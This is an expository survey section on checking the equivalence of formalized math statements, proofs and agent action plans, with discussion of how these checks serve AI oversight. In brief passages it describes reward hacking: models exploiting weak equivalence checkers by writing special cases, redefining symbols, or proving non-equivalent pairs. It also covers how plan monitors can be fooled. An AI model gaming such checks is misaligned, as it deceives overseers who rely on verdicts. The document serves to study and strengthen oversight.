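Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with BEq, which keeps the two implications but allows a language model to prove them using only eleven kinds of proof step. In one example, both statements claim that a finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One expresses the condition as "the number is even" and the other as "the number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2". The proof converts one condition into the other and then applies the assumed statement. On 200 pairs labelled by experts, all the pairs BEq accepted were equivalent, and 90.5% of its verdicts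 were correct.

Poiroux and colleagues replaced the model with a fixed list of proof strategies in BEq+, a checker that runs on an ordinary processor. They tested it on ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 pairs with human labels. Of the pairs that BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were equivalent, but it recognized only 48.3% of the equivalent pairs. Its scores for whole systems still had a correlation of 0.974 with those of human graders, so it is better suited to comparing translation systems than to judging a single output.

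The restrictions do not stop every irrelevant proof. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in which the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the pair because one of its closing steps found a proof of the reference in Lean's library.

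This matters more when the verdicts serve as rewards. *AIProver* (2026), which uses BEq+ to train a model, notes that when automation can prove a theorem on its own, any statement implies it, so BEq+ accepts a special case of the theorem as equivalent to it. For example, the candidate 5 + 0 = 5 could pass for the reference n + 0 = n. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to write such special cases. *AIProver* also scores the two directions of implication separately, so a candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference gets half credit.

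### Comparing premises and conclusions separately

Two studies from October 2026 address the problem by changing the definition of equivalence. Yu and colleagues propose Structure-Aware Equivalence, which requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Their program, ACE, tests this in three steps:

1. Normalize both statements. ACE moves quantifiers such as "for every x" to the front and separates the premises from the conclusion.
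2. Align the variables. Each variable in one statement needs a partner in the other, with the same type and the same kind of quantifier.
3. Compare the parts. If both statements have premises, Lean must prove that the premises are equivalent and, separately, that the conclusions are. If neither has premises, the two sides of each equation or inequality must match. If only one has premises, the statements are not equivalent.

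In "if x > 0, then x + y > 0" and "if b > 0, then a + b > 0", where all variables are natural numbers, ACE can pair x with b and y with a. The premises are then identical, and the conclusions b + a > 0 and a + b > 0 are equivalent because addition is commutative. ACE rejects the equivalence of Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2 at the second step, because 1 + 1 = 2 has no variables to pair with those in the theorem.

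The definition excludes some harmless changes. It does not count "if P, then Q" and "if not Q, then not P" as equivalent, although logicians treat them as interchangeable. It also treats a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different, because their corresponding sides have different values.

The definition can also count statements with different meanings as equivalent. For example, "if x > 0, then x · 0 = 0" and "if x > 0, then x + 1 > x" have the same premise, and both conclusions hold for every natural number. Lean can therefore prove that the conclusions are equivalent, so the definition counts the statements as equivalent. Without the premise, ACE would compare an equation with an inequality and reject the pair. Yu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would also compare the structure inside each part, but would reject more rewordings.

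The researchers tested ACE and BEq+ on ProofNetVerif after reviewing the pairs labeled "equivalent". They agreed with the label for 787 pairs and disputed it for 340, for example because the candidate used integers instead of natural numbers. The table shows how many pairs each checker accepted. It lists BEq+ twice, once with its own strategies and once with help from GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model.

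| Pairs | ACE | BEq+ | BEq+ with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (787) | 56.5–58.6% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| Disputed (340) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Not equivalent (2,236) | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With the stronger prover, BEq+ recognized more equivalent pairs, but it also accepted 16 non-equivalent pairs instead of 2. On 50 pairs of unrelated statements, such as n · 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings of text, BEq+ accepted 94–96%, depending on the prover, while ACE accepted none. The researchers chose these pairs because Lean could prove that the statements imply each other, so the pairs show how BEq+ fails, but the percentage doesn't measure how often it fails in practice.

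ACE returns "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "inconclusive". "Not equivalent" means that it ruled out every pairing it considered. But it gave this verdict to about 32% of the 787 equivalent pairs, mostly because it could not align their variables or quantifiers. The verdict therefore concerns the structure of the statements, and an overseer who took it as proof of a wrong translation would reject many correct ones.

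### A chain of allowed steps

*SemantEq* requires a chain of small changes that leads from the reference to the candidate, and another that leads back. It allows four kinds of step:

- Rearrange the logic, for example by turning "P and Q" into "Q and P".
- Replace an expression by using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's library.
- Change a variable, for example by putting a particular value in its place.
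- Weaken the statement, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and".

The library theorems act as rewrite rules that work in both directions. Steps that change a variable or weaken a statement can lose information, so the definition needs a second chain.

One test problem, from a 1996 American competition, concerns the average of the numbers 2 sin 2°, 4 sin 4°, and so on up to 180 sin 180°. The reference statement adds the numbers and multiplies the sum by 1/90, while the candidate statement divides each number by 90 before adding. One library equation rewrites (1/a) · b as b/a, and another divides a sum term by term. Together they turn the first statement into the second without proving the theorem itself, that the average is 1/tan 1°.

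Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such chains and then audits the proof that Lean has checked. The audits look for four faults, each of which lets a proof succeed without the assumed statement doing any work:

| Fault | Non-equivalent pairs accepted without this audit |
|---|---|
| The goal contains an extra claim that needs no help from the assumed statement | 19 |
| The proof uses a library theorem that supplies new content | 8 |
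| The proof derives a contradiction, from which anything follows | 3 |
| The same steps still reach the goal without the assumed statement | 2 |

The researchers assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to provoke errors. With all four audits, the program accepted none of them. Without the audits, it accepted 35, and BEq+ accepted 54. The first audit rejects, for instance, a candidate that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the claim that √2 is irrational.

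On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, *SemantEq* had a precision of 100% and a recall of 65.6%, compared with 95.8% and 61.8% for BEq+. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the checker accepts. These figures use labels that the researchers had revised. With the original labels, recall was 51.4% for *SemantEq* and 48.8% for BEq+. Recall therefore depended much more on the choice of labels than on the choice of checker.

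On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, giving the search 8.9 times as much computing time raised the number accepted only from 266 to 269. Many of the remaining pairs need a step that the search cannot perform, such as constructing a new mathematical object or proving an equation that the library lacks.

### Letting a model write the proof

A language model can take such steps, so the researchers asked GPT 5.6 Sol to write the proofs. They built a second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, to check how each proof uses the assumed statement. They tried several prompts on the 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. When the prompt asked only for the shortest proof that compiles, the model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the audit rejected all 43.

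| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 407) | Non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 2 |
| Search for a chain | 266 | 0 |
| Model's shortest proofs, audited | 309 | 0 |
| Model's best proofs, audited | 330 | 0 |

The best results came from a prompt that told the model to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement.

One of the rejected proofs shows how inventive a model can be. The reference states that if x is at most every member of a nonempty set and y is at least every member, then x ≤ y. It covers partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. The candidate covers only orders in which any two elements are comparable, so it looks too weak to imply the reference. But true and false themselves form such an order, with false below true. The model picked a member a of the set and applied the candidate to the truth values of three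 claims:

1. "True" is at most "x ≤ a", because x ≤ a holds.
2. "x ≤ a" is at most "x ≤ y", because a ≤ y, so the first claim implies the second.
3. By the candidate, "true" is at most "x ≤ y", which means that x ≤ y holds.

The proof is valid, but the audit rejects it because it derives the general theorem by applying the special case to objects that do not appear in the reference. The candidate is still a faithful translation of the original textbook exercise, but *SemantEq* compares it only with the reference, which is more general than the exercise.

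The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of the 104 pairs were originally labelled "equivalent", and the researchers reviewed 88 of them because their programs had failed to accept them. A pair that the audit wrongly accepted was therefore less likely to be reviewed and lose its label. A fairer test used 832 pairs that the original annotators had labelled as not equivalent. The search accepted none of these, and BEq+ accepted 8. However, the search did wrongly accept one pair in a part of ProofNetVerif that the researchers did not score.

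The definition doesn't guarantee this record. Some library equations hold only under a condition, and proving the condition can bring in outside mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such equations could connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent, so they treat acceptance as evidence of a faithful rewording. Their programs, like ACE, also accept a candidate that copies a mistake from the reference.

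### Comparing after full reduction

Feng and colleagues needed to compare definitions as well as theorems, and two definitions of a function can't imply each other. Their checker unfolds and computes both versions as far as possible, then checks whether the results are equal by Lean's built-in equality. If they are not, it tries to prove that they are equal with Lean's automated tactic grind. For a new data type, the two versions must have the same constructors, which are the basic ways to build a value of that type.

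The checker accepts both n + n and 2 · n as definitions of doubling. Full reduction probably can't show that they are equal, because Lean's rules for addition and multiplication get stuck when the second argument is a variable, so the grind tactic presumably proves it. Reduction does help when a model redefines a symbol to make its answer look right, because unfolding every definition exposes the change.

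The checker agreed with BEq+ on 90.9% of 19,072 comparisons between theorem statements. It accepted 1,036 that BEq+ rejected and rejected 708 that BEq+ accepted. The checker's second stage has the same weakness as mutual implication. Lean has an axiom that makes two statements equal if they imply each other, so grind can match two unrelated statements if it can prove both. The checker avoids such false matches only when grind is too weak to prove both statements.

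### Proofs as programs

Once two statements match, an overseer may want to know whether their proofs are essentially the same. Rewriting also applies to proofs, because Lean stores each proof as a program. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Proofs often contain detours. Someone may prove "A and B" and then use only A, or prove a general lemma and apply it only once. Two rewrite rules remove such detours:

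first(p, q) → p

(x ↦ t)(u) → t with u in place of x

The first rule discards the unused half of a pair. The second applies a function to an argument by replacing x with the argument. For a lemma, this means copying the proof of its assumption to each place where the lemma's proof uses that assumption.

Gerhard Gentzen studied the removal of detours in the 1930s, and Dag Prawitz developed the theory for proofs of this kind in 1965. In simple logics, such as the one with only "and" and "if … then", the rules are convergent, so every proof has exactly one normal form. Termination depends on types. Without them, applying the function x ↦ x(x) to itself reduces to the same expression, so the reduction never ends. In a typed system, x would have to be both a proof of A and a function that takes proofs of A as input, which no simple type allows.

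Normal forms can be enormously larger than the original proofs. Let "twice" be the function that turns any f into "apply f two times". As a proof, it shows that if A implies A, then A implies A. Applying "twice" to itself produces a function that applies f four times. The count then grows as follows:

| Proof | Number of times f appears in the normal form |
|---|---|
| twice twice | 4 |
| (twice twice) twice | 16 |
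| ((twice twice) twice) twice | 65,536 |
| (((twice twice) twice) twice) twice | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits |

With each additional copy, the new count is 2 to the power of the previous count. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time needed to decide whether two such programs are equal. The problem is decidable but can be infeasible in practice. Real mathematical proofs use the same lemmas many times, so they are poorly suited to full normalization.

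### Whether equal normal forms mean the same proof

In 1971 Prawitz proposed that two formal proofs represent the same proof exactly when the rules for removing detours connect them. This seems right in simple cases. For example, the statement "if A, then if A, then A" has two normal proofs. One derives A from the first assumption and the other derives it from the second. The rules don't connect them, so they count as different proofs.

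Kosta Došen and Zoran Petrić gave a mathematical reason not to add more rules. For the logic of "and" and "if … then", they started with the two rules above and a few natural additions, such as treating x ↦ f(x) as f. They showed that adding any further general rule for identifying proofs makes all proofs with the same assumptions and conclusion identical. A critic can still argue that the rules they started with already identify too many proofs.

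Lemmas are the main reason to doubt that two proofs with the same normal form are the same proof. Normalization erases the difference between a direct proof and one that uses a general lemma, even if the lemma explains why the theorem is true. A one-line proof can also have a normal form with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, and it is odd to call those two the same proof.

In other cases the standard seems too strict. Euclid's argument that there is always a larger prime multiplies some numbers, adds 1 and takes a prime factor of the result. One version multiplies all the whole numbers up to n, and another multiplies only the primes up to n. Most mathematicians would call these the same proof, but as programs they can return different primes, so their normal forms differ. For n = 5, the first calculates 121 and returns its prime factor 11, while the second returns 31, which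 is already prime.

The proposal has a worse problem in classical logic, which allows proof by contradiction. Yves Lafont gave an example in which normalization is not confluent. It starts with any two proofs p and q of a statement A, and an unrelated statement C. From p we can conclude "A or C". From q we can conclude "if C, then A", without using C. Combining the two gives a third proof of A, which contains a detour through C. Gentzen's rules for classical logic let us remove the detour by keeping either p or q. If removing a detour never changes which proof we have, then any two proofs of A must be the same.

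### Why Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal

Lean's rules for its built-in equality treat any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which is convenient when values depend on proofs. For example, a program may have to prove that a position lies within a list before it reads the entry there. If two parts of the program prove this differently, they should still get the same entry. Treating proofs as equal also lets Lean discard them when it compiles a program.

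Lean treats two proofs of the same statement as equal, even if one uses the reference and the other ignores it. Its equality therefore can't show whether a proof is original or whether it uses a given assumption, so SemantEq-ProofAudit has to read the stored proof itself.

The same rule makes the built-in equality undecidable, as Mario Carneiro showed in 2019. The argument turns the halting problem into a question about equality:

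1. Lean lets a function call itself if a proof shows that every series of calls comes to an end. To calculate one call, Lean has to expose one layer of that proof.
2. Given a program P, define a function that returns "stopped" if P has stopped after n steps, and otherwise calls itself with n + 1. Its calls can go on forever, so assume a false statement h, which claims that counting upwards always comes to an end.
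3. An assumption has no layers to expose. But from h we can build another proof of the same statement that does have one, and Lean's equality treats the two as equal. We can repeat this as often as we like.
4. The function's value at 0 therefore equals "stopped" exactly when P stops. A program that always decided this equality would solve the halting problem.

In practice, Lean uses an incomplete method to check whether two expressions are equal. It does not look for replacements such as the one in item 3, and it stops when it reaches a resource limit. It can even accept that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. If Lean finds two expressions equal, that result is reliable, but if it fails to, they may still be equal. A missed equality can force an author to add a step to a correct proof, but it can't make Lean accept a wrong one.

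### Adding rules to the built-in equality

Some proof assistants, including Agda, Rocq and Lambdapi, let users add rewrite rules to the built-in equality. With the rule 0 + n → n, for example, 0 + n equals n by computation, just as n + 0 does. Users then have fewer small steps to prove, but mistakes in the rules can damage the system itself.

Suppose a type T has two rewrite rules. One rewrites T to "functions from numbers to numbers" and the other rewrites it to "functions from numbers to truth values". Both results equal T, so they equal each other. The function that returns its input unchanged belongs to the first type, so it also belongs to the second. It should then return a truth value when applied to 3, but it returns 3. Confluence prevents this, because two different normal forms can't be equal under confluent rules. Jesper Cockx, Nicolas Tabareau and Théo Winterhalter published a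 method in 2021 for checking that added rules are confluent and preserve types. Agda has an optional confluence check.

A confluent rule can still be false. A rule that replaces "true" with "false" is terminating and confluent, but it would let users prove anything. Lean's simplifier avoids this risk by building a proof of every rewrite, which Lean's core program then checks.

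## Checking plans and action sequences

An AI system may propose to do an approved job in a different order, and an overseer then has to decide whether the change matters. If each action is a letter, a plan is a string, and an equation such as ab = ba means that two actions can trade places. Consider an agent that controls a house:

- a turns the alarm on.
- b closes the blinds.
- c turns the alarm off.

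The agent can close the blinds before or after either of the other actions. But the order of a and c matters, because the later one determines whether the alarm ends up on. Two actions are independent if their order doesn't matter, and dependent otherwise.

In *Introduction to Trace Theory*, Mazurkiewicz calls two strings trace equivalent if swapping independent neighbours can turn one into the other. The theory was developed in the 1970s for systems that do several things at once. Trace equivalence divides the six possible orders of the three actions into two groups: cba, bca and cab, which leave the alarm on, and abc, acb and bac, which leave it off.

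### When two actions are independent

Planning programs usually describe an action by the facts it needs, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Two actions are independent if they meet two conditions:

- Neither adds or deletes a fact that the other needs.
- Neither adds a fact that the other deletes.

The first condition ensures that each action is possible whether or not the other has already happened. The second ensures that both orders lead to the same state. Turning the alarm on and turning it off break the second condition, because one adds the fact "the alarm is on" and the other deletes it.

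A checker has to test for conflicts in both directions. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) lists them only from the earlier action to the later one. Suppose a plan deletes an old backup and then makes a new one. The first action adds nothing and the second deletes nothing, so the test as printed finds no conflict. But if the order were reversed, the agent would delete the backup it had just made.

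### Choosing which action goes first

We turn the equations ab = ba and cb = bc into rewrite rules by choosing which action of each pair goes first. Alphabetical order gives ba → ab and cb → bc. These rules terminate but are not confluent. The plan cba becomes cab under the first rule and bca under the second, and no rule applies to either result.

Completion, the procedure that adds missing rules, begins with cab → bca. This rule overlaps with ba → ab on caba, which leads to caab → bcaa, then caaab → bcaaa, and so on. For every n, completion needs the rule

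c·aⁿ·b → b·c·aⁿ

No finite set can replace these rules as long as we keep alphabetical order, because each value of n needs its own rule. The rules must rewrite c·aⁿ·b, since the equivalent string b·c·aⁿ comes earlier alphabetically. They can't do this by rewriting a shorter piece of it, since c·aⁿ and aⁿ·b already come first among their equivalents.

If b goes first instead, two rules are enough:

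ab → ba

cb → bc

Each step moves a b to the left, so the rules terminate. Both left sides end in b and neither begins with b, so they cannot overlap, and the rules are confluent. The rules turn both cba and cab into bca.

*Transitive Orientations, Möbius Functions, and Complete Semi-Thue Systems* (Diekert, 1988) gives the general condition. Each independent pair of actions gets an arrow from the one that should go first to the other. A finite convergent set of rules for these actions exists exactly when we can choose the arrows so that, whenever one runs from x to y and another from y to z, there is also one from x to z. Alphabetical order fails this condition because it gives arrows from a to b and from b to c, but a and c are dependent, so there is no arrow between them. Putting b first meets the condition because both arrows then start at b.

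Some sets of actions have no suitable arrows, such as five actions in a ring, each independent only of its two neighbours. If an action had one arrow coming in and one going out, its two neighbours would need an arrow between them, but they are dependent. So each action must have either two arrows going out or two coming in. These two kinds would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with five actions. Diekert notes that a program can quickly determine whether suitable arrows exist.

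### Grouping actions into parallel steps

Another normal form works for every independence relation. Cartier and Foata (2006), in *Commutation and Rearrangements*, a new edition of a 1969 monograph, group the actions of a plan into steps, so that all actions in the same step are independent of each other. A program reads the plan from left to right and places each action as follows:

1. If the action also occurs in the last step, or depends on an action there, start a new step with it.
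2. Otherwise, move it back past every step that contains neither the same action nor one it depends on, and add it to the earliest step it reaches.

For cab, the program first creates the step {c}. Since a depends on c, it goes into a new step, giving {c}{a}. The last action, b, is independent of both, so it goes into the first step. The result is {b, c}{a}, which is also the result for cba and bca. Cartier and Foata proved that every plan has exactly one such form, so two plans are equivalent exactly when their forms match. If every action takes a minute and independent actions can run at the same time, the number of steps is also the shortest possible duration in minutes.

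This form is less convenient for monitoring a plan while an agent carries it out. *Ergodic properties of concurrent systems* (2025) points out that the normal form of a plan's first few actions may not match the start of the whole plan's normal form. For example, the approved plan ab has the form {a, b}. After the agent has done a, its progress has the form {a}, which doesn't match the approved first step even though the agent has followed the plan. A monitor can instead cross each action off the approved plan as the agent performs it. It should raise an alert only if the action is not among those remaining, or if the agent has skipped an earlier action that must come before it.

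### Comparing dependent pairs

A checker can also test trace equivalence without computing a normal form. For each dependent pair of actions, it deletes all other actions from both plans and compares what is left. It must also check that each action occurs equally often in both plans. In the example, the only dependent pair is a and c. Deleting b turns both cba and cab into ca, so these plans are equivalent, but it turns acb into ac, so acb is not equivalent to them.

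Mazurkiewicz proves that equivalent plans always pass this kind of comparison. A short argument shows that plans that pass are equivalent:

1. Let x be the first action of one plan. The other plan also contains x, because the counts match.
2. Suppose some action y came before the first x in the other plan and depended on x. After we delete everything except x and y, one plan would start with x and the other with y. The comparison would have found this difference.
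3. So x is independent of everything before it in the other plan, and swaps can bring it to the front. Remove x from both plans and repeat.

*Algebraic Structure of Combined Traces* uses pairwise comparisons in an efficient test for more general plans, in which several actions can happen in one step.

### What swapping misses

Some actions are independent only in certain states. Suppose an agent makes payments of $30 and $40 from one account. If the account holds $100, both payments go through in either order. If it holds $50, only whichever payment is made first goes through. A checker with a fixed list of independent pairs has to treat the payments as dependent, so it will reject a harmless swap when the account holds enough for both.

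Plans with different actions can also have the same result. If the alarm is on at the start, the plan cba turns it off, closes the blinds and turns it back on. The plan b, which only closes the blinds, leaves the house in the same state, but swapping never adds or removes actions, so it can't turn one plan into the other.

We could add rules such as ca → a, since turning the alarm off and then on has the same result as turning it on. But combining such rules with swaps makes confluence much harder to check. *Combinatorial Rewriting on Traces* (Diekert, 1990) gives an example with a single rule, written here as x → yy. Suppose another action z is independent of x but not of y. Then xz and zx are the same plan, but the rule turns them into yyz and zyy, which are not equivalent. The rule has no overlaps, so it would be confluent if swaps were not allowed. For ordinary strings, confluence is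 decidable for finite sets of rules that always shorten the string, but it is undecidable for such rules when plans also allow swaps.

The most dangerous errors come from effects that the model of the actions leaves out. Suppose the alarm has a motion sensor that moving blinds trigger. The plan cba is safe because the alarm is off when the blinds close. The plan cab turns the alarm back on before the blinds close, so they set it off. If the description of b mentions only the blinds, the two plans will be equivalent under every method in this section so far. Confluent rules cannot prevent this false acceptance.

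### Removing unnecessary order

Planning programs often produce a full sequence even when much of the order is unnecessary. Deordering removes order constraints while ensuring that every remaining order still reaches the goal. Reordering can also reverse constraints. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) measure the result by "flex", the share of all pairs of actions that can occur in either order. In the plan cba, only c and a have a fixed order, so two of the three pairs can occur in either order and flex is 2/3.

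Swapping neighbouring actions can miss much of this freedom. Suppose a robot with one arm picks up a cup, puts it down on a shelf, then picks up a plate and puts it down too. No two neighbouring actions are independent, because the arm must be empty before each pickup. Yet the robot could move the plate first. Block deordering treats "pick up the cup, put it down" as one block and "pick up the plate, put it down" as another. The blocks can come in either order as long as the robot finishes one before it starts the other. Only two of the six pairs of actions then have a fixed order, so flex rises from 0 to 2/3.

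Islam and colleagues compared several methods on 3,345 plans from 46 domains used in planning competitions. Methods based on blocks achieved substantially higher flex than methods that use a solver to minimize the number of order constraints. This is possible because the solver's guaranteed minimum applies only to plans without blocks. In the robot example, a solver-based method can choose which object goes first, but it can't leave the choice open. The solver-based methods also returned nothing for many plans, while the block methods can stop at any time with a valid result.

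Togarepi and colleagues studied plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. The breakdown itself can require a certain order, which their methods have to preserve. On 71 competition problems, a simple test of each ordered pair reduced the average number of ordering constraints from 133.9 to 120.7, and a solver-based search reduced it to 120.5. The reduction ranged from zero in one domain to about 28% in another. The search gained little over the simple test, although many of the harder problems had no initial plan to improve.

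Deordering is a looser standard than trace equivalence because it requires only that the plan reach its stated goal. If the goal is just "the blinds are closed", all six orders of a, b and c are acceptable, even though three of them leave the alarm off. An overseer who wants the alarm on at the end has to include that in the goal.

### Planning problems written by models

A language model can also write the planning problem and leave the search for a plan to a conventional program. The overseer then has to check whether the model has described the right starting state and goal. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, compare a model's problem with a reference in three steps:

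1. Turn both problems into graphs, with nodes for objects and facts, and edges from each fact to the objects it mentions.
2. Expand each goal by adding every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. Check whether the graphs are identical apart from the names of the objects.

Suppose a robot arm has to stack two blocks. One goal requires only that block 1 is on block 2. Another also requires that block 2 is on the table, nothing is on block 1 and the arm is empty. These extra facts must be true in any state that satisfies the first goal, so both goals expand to the same graph. When the task is only to "build a tower of three blocks", the program can also accept any choice of blocks.

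The researchers proved that the test accepts exactly those problems that are equivalent under their definition. But the second step is fast only with code written for each domain, and they wrote this code for just three: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and a simplified task of painting floor tiles.

GPT-4o wrote problems that a planner could solve in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% matched the reference. Part of the gap came from a technical fault, in which models often added object types that the domain didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this fault. The percentages are probably a poor guide to current models, but the comparison still shows why checking that a problem has a solution is not enough, since a planner can also solve the wrong problem.

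### Learning dependencies from past runs

Many agents use tools whose preconditions and effects nobody has written down. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead infer the dependencies from logs of successful runs. In one example, an agent sets up cloud servers. After creating a network, it creates a subnet and a security group in either order. It must create the security group before adding access rules to it, and it can start the servers only when everything else is ready. The order varies between runs, and the method looks for the underlying constraints.

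The program models an agent as usually picking an action whose prerequisites are complete, with a preference for actions that many later ones depend on. It gives other choices a small probability to allow for mistakes in the logs. The program then samples many possible sets of constraints, giving more weight to those that explain the logs well, and estimates how likely each constraint is. It recovered the dependencies in cloud tasks and scientific workflows more accurately than the other methods the researchers tried.

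The program can tell from the logs that two actions are independent only if the logs contain both orders. If every run creates the subnet first, the program can't tell whether that order is required or just habitual. Even if agents chose the order by coin toss, five runs would all show the same order one time in 16. Language models probably vary the order less than a coin toss would, so Li and colleagues collected runs from several different models.

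An unnecessary ordering constraint only slows the agent down, but a missing one can make it start an action too early and crash. When the true dependencies are unknown, the researchers keep any constraint with an estimated probability of at least one third. The same caution makes sense for an overseer who compares plans, because an unnecessary constraint causes false rejections and a missing one causes false acceptances. But seeing both orders succeed is weaker evidence than a proof from preconditions and effects that the order doesn't matter. The motion sensor would not show up in the logs if "success" meant only that the blinds were closed.

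### Comparing final states or checking required steps

An overseer who has a safe copy of the environment can run both plans from the same starting state and compare the results. This needs no list of independent actions, and it accepts different routes to the same result. But it tests only the chosen starting state, and it can't detect a skipped step that wouldn't have changed the result. For example, a medical agent that recommends the right drug without checking for dangerous interactions leaves the same final record as one that checked.

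Another method is to write rules for which steps are required and in what order, then check each run against them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for such rules, which can state, for example, that every search must eventually lead to a citation, or that an agent must close every file it opens. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the rules the agent followed divided by the total weight of all rules.

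The alarm example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the alarm is on at the start and the approved plan is cba. The final states include only the alarm setting and the blinds. The ordering requirement is that the alarm be off when the blinds close.

| Proposed plan | Trace equivalence | Same final state | Required order |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| b | Reject | Accept | Reject |
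| cb | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Only the ordering rule detects that the blinds would set off the alarm in the first two plans. But it accepts the third plan, which leaves the alarm off, so the overseer should check the final state too.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks in which each tool does simple arithmetic. The table shows four of these models. "Order rules followed" refers to rules about the overall sequence of calls.

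| Model | Correct answers | Order rules followed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer in an order that broke the rules, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed more of the rules but was often wrong. Checking a plan therefore requires measuring both whether the answer is correct and whether the steps follow the rules.

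A program can also check the rules before each call and block a call that would break one. This doesn't work for every rule, because a rule that requires a citation "eventually" is not broken until the run ends. Blocking a call once with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised the overall score of five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule, which left the agent no chance to recover. Three of the models had their lowest overall scores with this version.

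Some of the violations may be harmless. The researchers derived each task's rules from a single correct run, so the rules can include ordering requirements the task doesn't need. For instance, some tasks require an agent to process every item in a list, and the items might not affect each other. Deriving the rules from dependencies between calls would avoid penalizing an agent for a harmless change of order. Required checks, such as the one for drug interactions, would still need their own rules, because there might be no later call that depends on them.

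## Using equivalence verdicts in oversight

An overseer can use the verdict "equivalent" to score an answer, count votes, test a translation or decide that nobody needs to read an output. The seriousness of an error and the right response to "unknown" both depend on the use.

| Use | Costlier error | What "unknown" should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Grading against a trusted reference | Either one for a test score, false acceptance for a training reward | A second checker instead of a zero |
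| Counting agreement among several outputs | False acceptance, because it turns disagreement into a majority | Count the outputs as disagreeing |
| Comparing a formula with its round trip through English | False acceptance, because a wrong formula then counts as checked | Treat the formula as unchecked |
| Choosing what people must read | False acceptance, because nobody reads the output | Send it to a person |

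In the last three uses, a false rejection mostly wastes time. But if there are too many, people end up reading nearly everything and the checker saves little work.

### Three translations that must agree

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks is a public service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies, such as refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. The service then checks each chatbot answer in four steps:

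1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is "the visitor has at least $50" and C is "the visitor may enter".
2. An SMT solver gives each pair a confidence score, which is the share of the translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. A translation that contradicted P would imply "if P, then C" for any C at all, so it doesn't count.
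3. If the score is below a threshold, the service reports an ambiguous translation and doesn't approve the answer. By default, all three translations must agree.
4. Otherwise, the solver compares the pair with the policy. The verdict is "valid" only if C follows from P and the policy's rules.

If two models give the conclusion "may enter" and the third gives "may not enter", the pair with "may enter" scores 2/3 and the pair with "may not enter" scores 1/3, so neither passes. The score tests only whether a translation implies "if P, then C", not the reverse, so a translation that claims more still counts in the pair's favour.

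An and colleagues give the example of a park where admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can cover up to half of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but this reduces their discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

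| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $23.13 in cash and $9 on credits |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The solver finds both cases, so it reports that the chatbot's answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it. Two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had judged the answer valid.

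### What the agreement rule costs

The researchers tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned correct answers. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Recall | 28.0% | 14.9% |
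| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approved. Soundness is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Much of the improvement came from approving fewer answers. If the service had approved 179 answers at the old error rate of 7.8%, 14 would have been wrong.

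The last row matters most to someone who relies on an approval. It depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, and in this test a third of the answers were wrong. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the service's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of approvals would be wrong.

An and colleagues accept the low recall because approving a wrong answer can cause real harm, for instance if it tells a customer that they qualify for an interest-free loan. An answer that fails can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a person. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

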